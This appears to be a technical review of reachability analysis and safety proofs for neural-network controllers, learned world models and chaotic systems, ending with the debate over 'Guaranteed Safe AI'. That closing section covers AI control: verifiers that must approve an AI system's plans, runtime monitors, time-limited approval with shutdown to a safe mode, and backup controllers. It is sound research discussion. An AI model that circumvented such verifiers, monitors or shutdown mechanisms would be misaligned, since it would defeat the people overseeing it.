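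The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously rather than at intervals, so it analyzes a different system from the other three. On a simple pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other tools proved the property. A proof for one control period therefore does not carry over to another. For attitude control, the immrax results table lists a violation while the accompanying text reports a successful proof.

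The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, and the main improvement has been speed. JuliaReach cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle some much larger networks in isolation, so much of the difficulty comes from the repeated interaction between network and plant.

### Splitting and training for verification

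The tools split the initial set along the variables that matter most. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 boxes, with eight pieces along each of three variables and two along a fourth. Eight pieces along each of the six uncertain variables would have given 262,144 boxes. The best split also depends on the tool. For a four-variable problem with a rotating weight on a cart, CROWN-Reach needed 12 boxes and JuliaReach needed 240.

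Changing the controller can save more work than improving the splitting. The navigation problem has two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One learned from individual states through standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error. The other trained on whole sets of states, so that it learned to behave similarly across each set. CORA verified the second network about 180 times faster than the first. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the second instead of 640, and JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the second.

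A developer can choose among many controllers that perform a task and keep one whose reachable sets are easy to bound, whereas the dynamics of a bridge or a planet are fixed. But robust training does not guarantee that a controller is correct. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the controller labelled "more robust" violates its specification, although that specification is stricter than the other controller's.

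### Proofs on a learned model

If the model of the environment is also a neural network, k steps of the controller and model form one deep network. A tool can bound this network's output directly from the initial set, which preserves the dependencies between variables across all k steps. But the bounds loosen as the network deepens, and memory use grows with k. The alternative is to compute a box every few steps and restart from it, which saves memory but discards the dependencies at each restart.

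For the earlier controller with two tracking errors, restarting from a box at every step never shrank the bound. Restarting every five steps gives a bound of 1/16 after ten steps, compared with a true value of 1/32. Occasional restarts can therefore loosen the bound only a little, if the steps between them preserve the links between the two errors.

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, use such restarts while training controllers with a penalty on any overlap between the verifier's computed reachable set and the unsafe states. Training begins with a one-step horizon and gradually lengthens it. The method stores regions that came close to failing so that later training does not undo earlier proofs. It splits the initial set along the variables whose width contributes most to the overlap. If one controller cannot cover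 every initial state, the method trains several and selects among them by the initial state.

The table gives the longest horizon over which every allowed starting state was provably safe. The comparison column shows the best result from five other safe-learning methods on each task.

| Task | Variables | Verified steps | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
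| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Among published results that give a sound and useful worst-case bound for a learned dynamics model, the largest model appears to have 12 variables, with a horizon of 15 steps, and the longest horizon appears to be 80 steps, with three variables.

The improvement over other methods varies more between tasks than the step counts suggest. In lane following, four of the five comparison controllers were provably safe over 80 steps from more than 98% of the initial set, so the new method mainly dealt with the remaining corner cases. Its average reward was also lower, at 214 against 383 for the best competitor. On the three-dimensional drone, four of the five comparison controllers were not verified as safe over 15 steps from any part of the initial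 set.

Each episode lasts 500 steps, and the proofs cover only 3% to 16% of it. Wu and colleagues simulated their controllers from ten million starting states for each task and saw no violations over a full episode. The drone proof probably stops at step 15 because the bounds become too loose rather than because the drone is about to crash, though simulation cannot confirm this.

*Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) instead proposes applying Hamilton-Jacobi methods to a learned model. This avoids accumulating enclosure errors, but it again requires a grid over the state space, so it suits only systems with a few variables.

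### From the learned model to the real system

All these proofs assume that the learned model is the true system. Wu and colleagues state that their verifier treats the network representing the dynamics as known. A claim about a real drone also requires a bound on the difference between the model and the drone, and this difference accumulates too.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the standard result. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two points. Suppose the model's one-step prediction is within Δ of the truth for every state and action. Let K be the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true system. For a fixed sequence of actions, the error after n steps is then at most

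Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

This is the same recursion as for reachable-set error, with Δ as the error added at each step. With Δ = 0.001, the bound after 100 steps is 0.01 for K = 0.9, 0.1 for K = 1 and 138 for K = 1.1. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so it cannot be improved in general. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reaches an equally pessimistic conclusion about models whose constant is well above 1.

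K is the smaller of the two constants, so training a smoother model can lower it even if the real system stretches distances. This doesn't solve the problem, because the smoother model must then be less accurate, which makes Δ larger. For example, if the true system moves two states from 1 apart to 1.1 apart and the model leaves them 1 apart, at least one of the model's predictions is off by 0.05 or more.

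The theorem is hard to use in a safety proof for two reasons. The accuracy Δ must hold for every state and action, but a test on sample data measures the error only at the samples. For random systems, the theorem also uses the Wasserstein distance as its measure of error, which is the average distance one would have to move the predicted outcomes to match the real ones. A value of 0.001 could mean that every outcome is off by 0.001, or that one in a thousand is off by 1. That one outcome may be a crash, so a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a set that encloses every reachable state.

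### Certificates for world models

In many recent world models, an encoder turns observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that the model has learned to use as a summary, and a predictor advances this state step by step instead of predicting the physical state directly. In *Certified World Models*, Hongbo Wang (2026) uses symmetry to determine when such predictions carry a guarantee.

A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its prediction in the same way. For a robot that pushes a block across a table, rotating the scene by 90 degrees should rotate the predicted path by 90 degrees. The main theorem assumes that the encoder and the predictor respect the symmetry exactly, that the real environment respects it too, and that the transformation preserves distances between latent states. A further assumption about the planner extends the result to the cost of the plans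 it chooses.

Under these assumptions, the model's prediction error is the same in every symmetric version of a situation, for any horizon and any sequence of actions. Checking the basic symmetries is enough, because combinations inherit the property. In one test, six checks covered all 64 combinations of six two-way symmetries. The theorem does not guarantee that the error is small. A model that misplaces the block by 30 centimetres in one orientation does so in all of them. The assumption about the environment can also fail easily, for example if the table slopes or has a wall on one side.

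If the symmetry is only approximate, the mismatch grows with the horizon. Its growth depends on the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average increase per step in the logarithm of a small difference. For positive λ, a mismatch of ε reaches a fixed tolerance after about log(1/ε)/λ steps, up to a constant. The error recursion gives the same logarithmic horizon for K above 1. Zero λ corresponds to K equal to 1, and negative λ to K below 1. Wang shows that the logarithmic limit is the best possible for a method given only the size of the mismatch.

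The largest experiment used Lorenz-96, a chaotic test system with 40 variables. An equivariant network reproduced the system's growth rates closely, but an ordinary network trained on the same data overestimated the fastest rate by a factor of about 3.4, which makes predictions appear to expire 3.4 times too early. With a fixed number of observations, the forecast error exceeded its tolerance in a median of 10% of steps when the equivariant model was used to schedule them, compared with 63% for the ordinary model.

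A 10% violation rate may be good enough for deciding when to take a measurement, but a reachability proof allows no violations. These experiments also do not enclose the system's possible states over a horizon, so they are not comparable with the 12-variable drone result. The logarithmic law gave no useful prediction for a simulated pushing task, where λ is close to zero. The paper includes a stricter certificate, computed from the learned model's slopes, which it describes as sound. That certificate is tight only for a special class of uniformly chaotic systems and gives no horizon for others.

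Later work by the same author narrows the claims. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) calls its certificate a "distributional audit rather than a global reachability guarantee". The certificate describes how a model performs on situations like those in the test data. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lyapunov rates alone overestimate how long a learned model can go without new observations. Its method adds a margin calibrated on the drift seen in actual runs of the model.

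Other researchers certify only parts of a world model. *World Models in Pieces* shows that an agent cannot be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. It therefore uses specially designed tasks to test whether the agent correctly predicts particular important transitions, such as opening a key door. For the transitions that pass, it proves that the agent's implied predictions are accurate. Such a guarantee could apply to a long plan only while the plan stays on certified transitions.

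Most world models have no bounds of any kind. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain external to the model. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) reports that classical simplified models of physical systems have certified horizons of tens of seconds. Learned latent models produce stable predictions over much longer horizons and in harder domains, but the evidence for those horizons is empirical, and according to the paper these models are not ready for mission-critical use without certification.

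## Ways to certify long horizons without following the set step by step

A method that follows the reachable set computes a new enclosure at every step, so a growth factor K above 1 limits the horizon even for the best method. Some safety proofs avoid this limit by not following the set to the end of the horizon. They show instead that the system cannot leave a region, that its trajectories converge, that a safe manoeuvre always remains available, or that failures are rare.

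### Sets that no trajectory leaves

An invariant is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves. If an invariant contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe for all time. To show that a set is invariant in continuous time, it is enough to check that the motion at every boundary point leads inward. In discrete time, the check is that one step maps the set into itself. The lane-keeping controller in the neural-network example has a simple invariant, since a vehicle within 0.04 of the lane centre stays within 0.04 forever.

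With two or more variables, the shape of the set matters. Consider a mass on a spring with friction, where x is the position, v is the velocity, and w is a push of up to 0.1 in either direction that can change at any moment:

ẋ = v, v̇ = −x − v + w.

A tilted ellipse around the resting point can be invariant, unlike an upright box, which the mass leaves through the right-hand side wherever v is positive. Let V = x² + xv + v². Then V changes at the rate −V + (x + 2v)w. Since |x + 2v| is at most 2√V, this rate is at most −V + 0.2√V, which is negative whenever V exceeds 0.04. Every ellipse V ≤ c with c above 0.04 is therefore invariant.

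Suppose x and v both start between −0.5 and 0.5, and positions more than 1 from the centre are unsafe. The largest value of V in the starting box is 0.75, at the corner (0.5, 0.5), and the ellipse V ≤ 0.75 extends exactly to x = 1. A few lines of algebra thus prove safety over an unlimited horizon.

The function V − 0.75 is a barrier certificate, which is a function B that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and decreasing along every trajectory wherever B = 0. A trajectory can become unsafe only if B rises above zero along it, and the last condition prevents this.

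An invariant can be much larger than the reachable set. In the example, the mass never gets further than about 0.66 from the centre. If the pushes can be as strong as 0.5, the smallest invariant ellipse of this shape is V ≤ 1, which extends to x = 1.15. This ellipse no longer proves that the mass stays within 1, but an accurate step-by-step calculation still would, because the true limit is about 0.77.

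Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups*, report a failure of this kind for aerial vehicles. For each moment of a planned flight, they calculate a set that contains every possible tracking error. They compare the resulting tube of sets with an earlier method that uses one invariant ellipsoid for the whole flight. The tubes gave tighter bounds in simulations and real quadrotor flights. Under larger disturbances with the same feedback gain, the earlier method found no valid ellipsoid, while the tubes remained valid.

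Finding an invariant takes more work in high dimensions. For a stable linear system, a computer can find an invariant ellipsoid in polynomial time, and a quadratic function of 24 variables has only 300 quadratic coefficients. Nonlinear systems often need functions of higher degree. For polynomial systems, a common technique is sum-of-squares programming, which looks for a B whose conditions the computer can write as sums of squares, which are never negative. If the conditions have degree 8 in 24 variables, the computer has to solve for a symmetric matrix with 20,475 rows and about 210 million distinct entries. If the search fails at the chosen degree, a certificate may still exist.

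### Searching a grid until no new boxes appear

A reachability calculation can also produce an invariant if it stops finding new states. Collins and Goldsztejn (2008), in *The Reach-and-Evolve Algorithm for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, cover a bounded region with a grid of boxes and keep a list of the boxes that the system may reach. For each listed box, the program encloses the box's image after one step and adds every grid box that the image touches to the list. The program eventually finishes because the grid is finite and each box is processed only once. If no image extends beyond the grid, the listed boxes then contain all of their own images and therefore form an invariant.

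Collins and Goldsztejn tested the program on the Hénon map, a chaotic system that moves a point (x, y) to (y + 1 − 1.4x², 0.3x). Chaos stretches small sets at every step, but the stretched images keep landing on boxes already on the list. The program finished with an enclosure they describe as sharp.

Rounding an image up to whole grid boxes has the same effect as letting the system jump by up to a box width at each step, so the list may include boxes that no real trajectory reaches. To reduce this excess, the program can follow each box for M steps before rounding. Collins and Goldsztejn expect the computing time to grow roughly in proportion to M, whereas the computation needed for a finer grid typically grows exponentially with the dimension. Because the program processes only the boxes it reaches, a finer grid needs far less computation if the reachable states fill little of the space.

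### The Lorenz attractor

The best-known proof of this type concerns three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere. Simulated trajectories settle on a thin, folded set called the Lorenz attractor, where they circle two points in an irregular sequence. Almost all neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially, so a tiny set of starting states soon spreads over the whole attractor, and any enclosure that follows it must become at least as large.

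The mathematician Stephen Smale listed whether the equations really behave this way among his problems for the twenty-first century. Tucker (2002) proved that they do in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*.

Tucker examined where trajectories cross the plane on which the third variable equals 27. Following a trajectory from one downward crossing to the next turns the three-dimensional flow into a two-dimensional map. His program started with one small square in the plane, 1/128 wide, and enclosed its trajectories until they returned. It then added every grid square that the returning set touched and repeated the process. It stopped at 7,260 squares, and the symmetry of the equations gives a matching set on the other side. Every trajectory that starts in these squares keeps returning to them, except those that run into the origin.

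Each calculation covers only one lap, so errors do not accumulate from one lap to the next. Within a lap, the program limits wrapping by bisecting any rectangle that grows beyond a set size. The number of squares stays manageable because the system shrinks volumes by a factor of almost a million per unit of time, so the returning pieces pile up along thin strips instead of spreading across the plane.

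To prove chaos, Tucker also had to show that the map stretches small differences. He gave each square a cone, a range of directions at least 5 degrees wide. The program proved that the map sends every direction in a square's cone into the cones of the squares where its points land, and it also calculated the minimum stretching.

Some regions shrink differences in every direction, in one place possibly to 12% of their length. Trajectories enter the most strongly shrinking regions just after passing close to the origin, where the stretching is very strong. Tucker therefore looked at several laps together. After an initial piece, every orbit divides into pieces of at most 31 laps, and each piece stretches differences by a factor of more than 2.79.

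The numerical method cannot handle the neighbourhood of the origin, because the system is at rest at the origin and some trajectories take infinitely long to reach it. The program stops when a set enters a small cube around the origin, and formulas that Tucker derived by hand determine where the set comes out. According to *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018), more than half of Tucker's thesis is about these formulas. The computer part took about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

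Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his programs, so Immler rechecked the numerical results with a solver that he had proved correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. This took 131 hours of processor time. An earlier version of the solver had needed about 7,000 hours just to enclose the attractor, without the cones. The new version takes about 3 hours for that step, mostly because it splits sets less aggressively and uses fewer intermediate planes, which Immler placed by hand. Each plane adds over-approximation, so he kept only the useful ones. Immler's proof still assumes that Tucker's formulas near the origin are correct.

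Other researchers have proved similar results for related systems. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) proves that the Rössler system has a region that trajectories keep returning to. *Computer assisted proof of the existence of the Lorenz attractor* (2017) covers the Shimizu-Morioka system for a range of parameter values. Tucker's attractor also persists if the coefficients of the equations change slightly, which would matter for a safety proof because a model's coefficients are never exactly right. But all three systems have only three variables.

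These proofs also do not show where a trajectory will be at a given time. Tucker's theorem could support the claim that the system never leaves a certain region, but it does not determine which side of the attractor a trajectory will be on after 100 laps.

### Contraction

A system is contracting if any two trajectories under the same disturbances approach each other at a guaranteed rate. Contraction makes K less than 1 in the recursion w' = Kw + e, so the width settles at or below e/(1 − K), however long the horizon.

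The spring example is contracting. If two copies of the mass receive the same pushes, the pushes cancel in the difference between them. For this difference, V has derivative −V, so the distance √V is multiplied by about 0.61 per unit of time. If one copy instead receives pushes of up to 0.1 and the other receives none, the pushes add at most 0.079 to the distance per unit of time. Two copies that start at the same point therefore stay within a distance of 0.079/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.2, which corresponds to at most 0.23 in position. One simulation without pushes, with a margin of 0.23 on either side, is thus enough to bound the position for all time from that starting point. A rigorous proof would also have to add the simulation's own error, which contraction keeps bounded too.

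The argument also works for a vehicle that follows a changing path, because it does not require the system to settle at a resting point. Control contraction metrics, which Huang and colleagues mention in their work on aerial vehicles, give tubes around every feasible planned trajectory in this way.

The difficulty is finding a measure of distance that shrinks throughout the region. In the simplest case, each variable damps itself more strongly than all the other variables together can push it. A program can check this with one inequality per variable, so even a system with thousands of weakly coupled variables may be easy to certify. The spring fails this test because its position has no damping of its own, so the proof needs the tilted measure V. For a nonlinear system, the best measure may vary from state to state. With 24 variables, such a measure is a symmetric matrix with 300 distinct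 entries, each a function that can depend on all 24 variables.

Contraction also rules out some ordinary behaviour. If a vehicle may pass an obstacle on either side, two almost identical starting points can lead to opposite sides. Their trajectories have to separate, so the system cannot be contracting there under any measure of distance.

### One unstable direction among infinitely many

Many large systems contract in all but a few directions, so a proof can concentrate on those few. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes flame fronts and some chemical waves, is an extreme example. Its state is a curve described by infinitely many variables: the strengths a₁, a₂, a₃, … of the sine waves that make it up. Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2017) proved in *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* that the equation has chaotic solutions.

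In their version, the linear part of the equation makes wave k grow at the rate k²(1 − 0.1212k²). Waves 1 and 2 grow at rates of 0.88 and 2.06, and all the others decay, with wave 16 decaying at a rate of about 7,700. The nonlinear part transfers energy between waves, but this effect increases much more slowly with k than the damping does.

The program stores an interval for each of the first 15 waves and bounds all the others with one formula, |a_k| ≤ S/1.5ᵏ. It checks that whenever one of these higher waves reaches its bound, the damping outweighs anything the other waves can add and pushes the wave back inside. This is the boundary check for an invariant, applied to infinitely many variables at once. *Computer-assisted proof of heteroclinic connections in the one-dimensional Ohta-Kawasaki model* (2017) uses the same technique, called self-consistent bounds, for a different equation.

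To prove chaos, Wilczak and Zgliczyński placed 24 small sets at and between two periodic solutions, with a chain of sets leading from each solution to the other. The system stretches each set in one direction. A computer program verified that each set's image extends all the way across the next set in that direction and fits inside it in all the others. Therefore, for any sequence of the two periodic solutions, some trajectory visits their neighbourhoods in that order. The sequence can be infinitely long, even though each calculation covers only a short time.

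To prepare the proof, Wilczak and Zgliczyński used extensive simulations to find the periodic solutions and the routes between them. They set the cross-sections almost perpendicular to the flow because this reduced overestimation. Near one periodic solution, the system stretches sets by a factor of only about 1.8 per return, so they checked two or more returns at a time, which left more room for over-approximation.

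Their theorem is also weaker than Tucker's. It proves that certain chaotic trajectories exist and stay bounded, but not that every trajectory starting near them stays bounded. A safety proof would need to cover all of them. *A simple rigorous integrator for semilinear parabolic PDEs* (2026) handles the same equation step by step. It encloses one solution over a fixed time but does not prove that the stable periodic solution that seems to lie nearby exists.

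### Short proofs with a fallback

A system that can measure its state while it runs does not need a single proof for the whole horizon. In the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A monitor lets the complex controller act only while the backup could still take over and keep the system safe. The complex controller therefore needs no proof and can be a neural network of any size.

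A car, for example, could always keep a verified plan that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill in a permitted place. Before each new action, the monitor tries to prove that the car could take the action and then still carry out a safe manoeuvre. If the proof succeeds, the car takes the action. If the proof fails or takes too long, the car carries out the manoeuvre from its previous plan. The car therefore always has a verified plan, and it remains safe for as long as it can stay in the safe state. This is why the safe state has to be an invariant.

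Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds and 14 metres to stop. If it checks a new plan every half second, each proof has to cover 2.5 seconds and 21 metres of road. An hour's drive takes 7,200 of these proofs. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and K = 1.1, the initial uncertainty grows about elevenfold during each proof. In a single proof for the whole hour, it would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁹⁰. The short proofs avoid this because new sensor readings replace the old uncertainty at the start of each one.

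In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested this kind of online verification in a real vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their method calculates the area the vehicle could occupy, given sensor noise and disturbances, and checks that it never overlaps the areas other road users could occupy. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain that the check has to happen during the drive because every traffic situation is different and there are too many to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones.

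In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to urban traffic. Their verifier checks an ordinary motion planner's proposed trajectories and provides fallbacks in dangerous situations. It guarantees what they call legal safety, meaning the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

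They tested the verifier on critical scenes recorded in real traffic. According to the paper's abstract, as reprinted by Inverse, the vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), Althoff says that the verifier did not make the simulated driving any worse and brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies. The guarantee does not rule out a collision if someone runs a red light, and the simulations give little evidence of how often real drivers break traffic rules.

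A fallback removes the long horizon, but each short proof still has to handle every relevant variable and finish before the system needs to act. Driving is a favourable case because the final check concerns areas on a two-dimensional road and a car can reach a safe state within seconds. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to include a route to a runway. If an action is irreversible and its consequences appear only much later, the proof has to cover the whole period until they appear. Loose enclosures are less of a problem than in a single long proof, since they make a car brake unnecessarily but do not make it unsafe.

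### Bounds on the probability of failure

The proofs so far assume that disturbances stay within fixed limits. Some random disturbances have no such limits, so no bounded set contains every possible outcome. For these, a proof can instead give an upper bound on the probability that the system becomes unsafe.

The simplest way to bound the probability of failure is to simulate the system N times with random starting states and disturbances. If no run fails, the probability of failure is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a higher probability would produce N runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension or the horizon, which affect only how long each simulation takes. Wu and colleagues simulated their neural-network controllers ten million times per task without a violation. If the starting states were independent random draws, the probability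 of failure over a full episode in their model is below about 3 in 10 million, with the same confidence.

This is much weaker than a proof for every starting state. Violations can be so rare that random runs miss them, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan's simulations did, and still be easy for an opponent or an optimiser to find.

Random runs can also produce a set, such as the smallest box that contains N simulated trajectories in n dimensions. If one more trajectory is simulated, at most 2n of the N + 1 trajectories can stick out of the box around the others, one for each face. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to be the last one, so the probability that the new trajectory leaves the original box is at most 2n/(N + 1). For the robot arm with 24 variables, about 48 million runs reduce this probability to one in a million. The number of runs needed for a given probability grows only in proportion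 to the dimension, unlike the number of boxes in splitting.

A probabilistic tube is a sequence of sets, one per step, each of which contains the state with a given probability. We can calculate it from the distribution of the disturbances. Suppose a lane-keeping controller halves the vehicle's error at each step, and random gusts then add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the long run, the vehicle's error has a standard deviation of 0.023, and the chance that it exceeds 0.113 in either direction at any given step is 10⁻⁶. The size of the sets grows modestly with dimension. For independent normal errors of equal size, a ball that leaves out the state with probability 10⁻⁶ has a radius of 4.9 standard deviations for one variable and about 8.5 for 24.

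By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure over the horizon is at most the sum of the per-step failure probabilities, even if the failures are dependent. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per step therefore gives at most a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous.

This growth is linear, and a slightly wider tube can offset it. To keep the total failure probability at 1% over a million steps, the probability per step has to be 10⁻⁸, which makes the tube in the lane-keeping example only 17% wider. But the 17% figure assumes that the normal distribution is accurate for extremely rare gusts, about which there is little data. Confirming a probability of 10⁻⁸ by random sampling would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

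A planner that tests a million plans in simulation and picks one that never failed may have picked a dangerous plan that passed by chance. For the 95% confidence to hold for all million plans together, each plan needs about 5.6 times as many runs as it would if tested alone.

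## The argument over proving long AI plans safe

Researchers developed long-horizon reachability methods using cars, drones and well-known equations. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have argued about whether similar proofs could cover a general AI system carrying out a plan of hundreds or thousands of actions on computers, in laboratories or through people. Much of the argument concerns how quickly the set of possible outcomes grows, which reachability researchers have measured for other systems.

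### A verifier between the AI system and the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system may act only after a verifier has approved its output, such as a program, a control policy or a plan. The verifier uses a world model and a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of acceptable effects. Because the verifier checks only the output, the AI system itself can remain an opaque neural network.

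"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels consist of various kinds of testing. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. A reachability proof belongs at level 9 because it shows that the probability of failure is zero in the model.

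Their examples differ greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program from C to Rust, both of which have exact rules. Another is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes and proves that they stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Such a proof would need a horizon of decades and a model of the atmosphere, which is chaotic.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the horizon by having the operator approve the AI system for only a limited period. If the verifier cannot approve it again at the end, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A monitor compares the world model's predictions with what happens, and a trustworthy backup takes over if they disagree. Shorter periods make each proof easier, as they do for a car that checks a new plan every half second.

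However, even if the system acts only for a limited time, its effects can last longer. If an AI system stores two chemicals together on Monday and shuts down on Tuesday, they may still catch fire on Friday. The proposal's definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter for safety. The proof therefore has to cover events through Friday, or show that on Tuesday somebody can still prevent the fire.

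### The critics' case

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the proposal and declined an offer of co-authorship. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification, but that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

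Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered him and other critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds replied in a comment that it was "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous over-approximations were feasible. He also accused advocates of changing the subject by citing well-understood, closed domains to defend feasibility and dangerous general AI to defend importance.

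His claim about over-approximations does not hold for all systems. Tools have computed useful reachable sets for linear systems with thousands of variables and for a 12-variable quadrotor under a neural-network controller. The claim fits the evidence much better when limited to open-ended environments, since the successful proofs all concern systems with a compact mathematical description.

Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but says monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but a reachability proof applies only while its model matches the world, and a monitor can detect when it no longer does.

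In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post proposing projects for the field, one commenter predicted that interval bounds on a large language model in ordinary use would become too loose to be informative, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers varies between runs and a sound bound has to assume the worst rounding error every time. A defender of the projects replied that better methods track the correlations between variables or split the intervals, but conceded that bounding such networks might not be fruitful. The defender proposed that the AI system instead produce a simple program or control policy and a proof that it is safe. The first commenter answered that requiring this for every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly make AI systems cripplingly uncompetitive.

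If we ask for a separate program or policy, the proof no longer has to cover the large network, but it still has to cover the effects on the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that it can. He writes that researchers may, at best, obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's physical behaviour "over short periods of time".

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to prove that certain bugs could not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the total risk to programming and software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

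Dickson also argues that nobody can build the necessary models or measure their starting conditions. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, he writes, one would have to simulate years of its activity in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

A safety proof can start from ranges instead of exact values, so it does not need such precise predictions. Dickson's objection about missing data is strong for processes that amplify small differences (growth factor K above 1) and weak for processes that settle down (K below 1).

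### Soundness without exactness

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. This can be true, and enough for a safety proof, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

For viruses, she proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check requires a model of how pairs of proteins interact on a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. It is a loose over-approximation because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating years of illness by checking for one early event that the later harm depends on.

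It is sound only if harm cannot happen any other way. Dickson mentions that someone could instead use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The prediction of which proteins interact would also need a guaranteed error bound. In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, describes a simpler check, in which a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list. The machine would need no model of the human body, but the board would still have to judge the sequences.

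Ammann also argues that a model can leave out most physical detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model. Three extra springs imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no certified error bound. It was good enough for training, but it cannot support a proof without one.

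She considers it an open question how long a horizon such proofs can cover, but argues that even proofs over short horizons would help a lot, especially if a backup controller can take over.

The two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests. Dickson expects guarantees over short periods at best, and Ammann considers short guarantees valuable. Ammann also restricts the proposal to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, which excludes many systems with K above 1. She does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. The remaining dispute is largely about how many important tasks fit within these limits.

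Electricity grids are one of her examples of a good fit. The competition's five-generator grid, which only CORA could verify, had a horizon of five seconds. A day is 17,280 times as long, and a national grid has many more generators, so a proof for a real grid would need a simpler model or a way to divide the grid into parts.

### ARIA's programme and a bet on a lock

Dalrymple was affiliated with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, when the proposal appeared. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds, among other things, a language for writing world models that can express both probabilities and uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to. Such a language would make it easier to state honestly what a plan might do, but it would not by itself shrink the set of possible outcomes.

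Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" in his comment under Ammann's post. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old and pointed to ARIA-funded projects as future tests, but agreed there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

Hatfield-Dodds has also bet $10,000 against $1,000 on a small physical test of formal proof, a mechanical lock proved impossible to pick. He wins if nobody has designed such a lock and made at least three of them by the end of 2026. If somebody has, the bet depends on whether experts can pick the lock by the end of 2027. A co-author of the proposal took the bet, and later put the chance of meeting the timetable below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

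The lock has few parts and its proof needs no long horizon, so the bet instead tests whether the designer can define what counts as picking, model the metal accurately and manufacture what the model describes. Proving an AI plan safe raises the same difficulties, even before the reachable set starts to grow.

### Where AI plans are harder to enclose

Engineers can write down equations for a beam or a quadrotor, but nobody has them for a company's computer network and the people who use it. Much of the world model would therefore have to be learned or estimated, and proofs on learned models have so far covered only short horizons.

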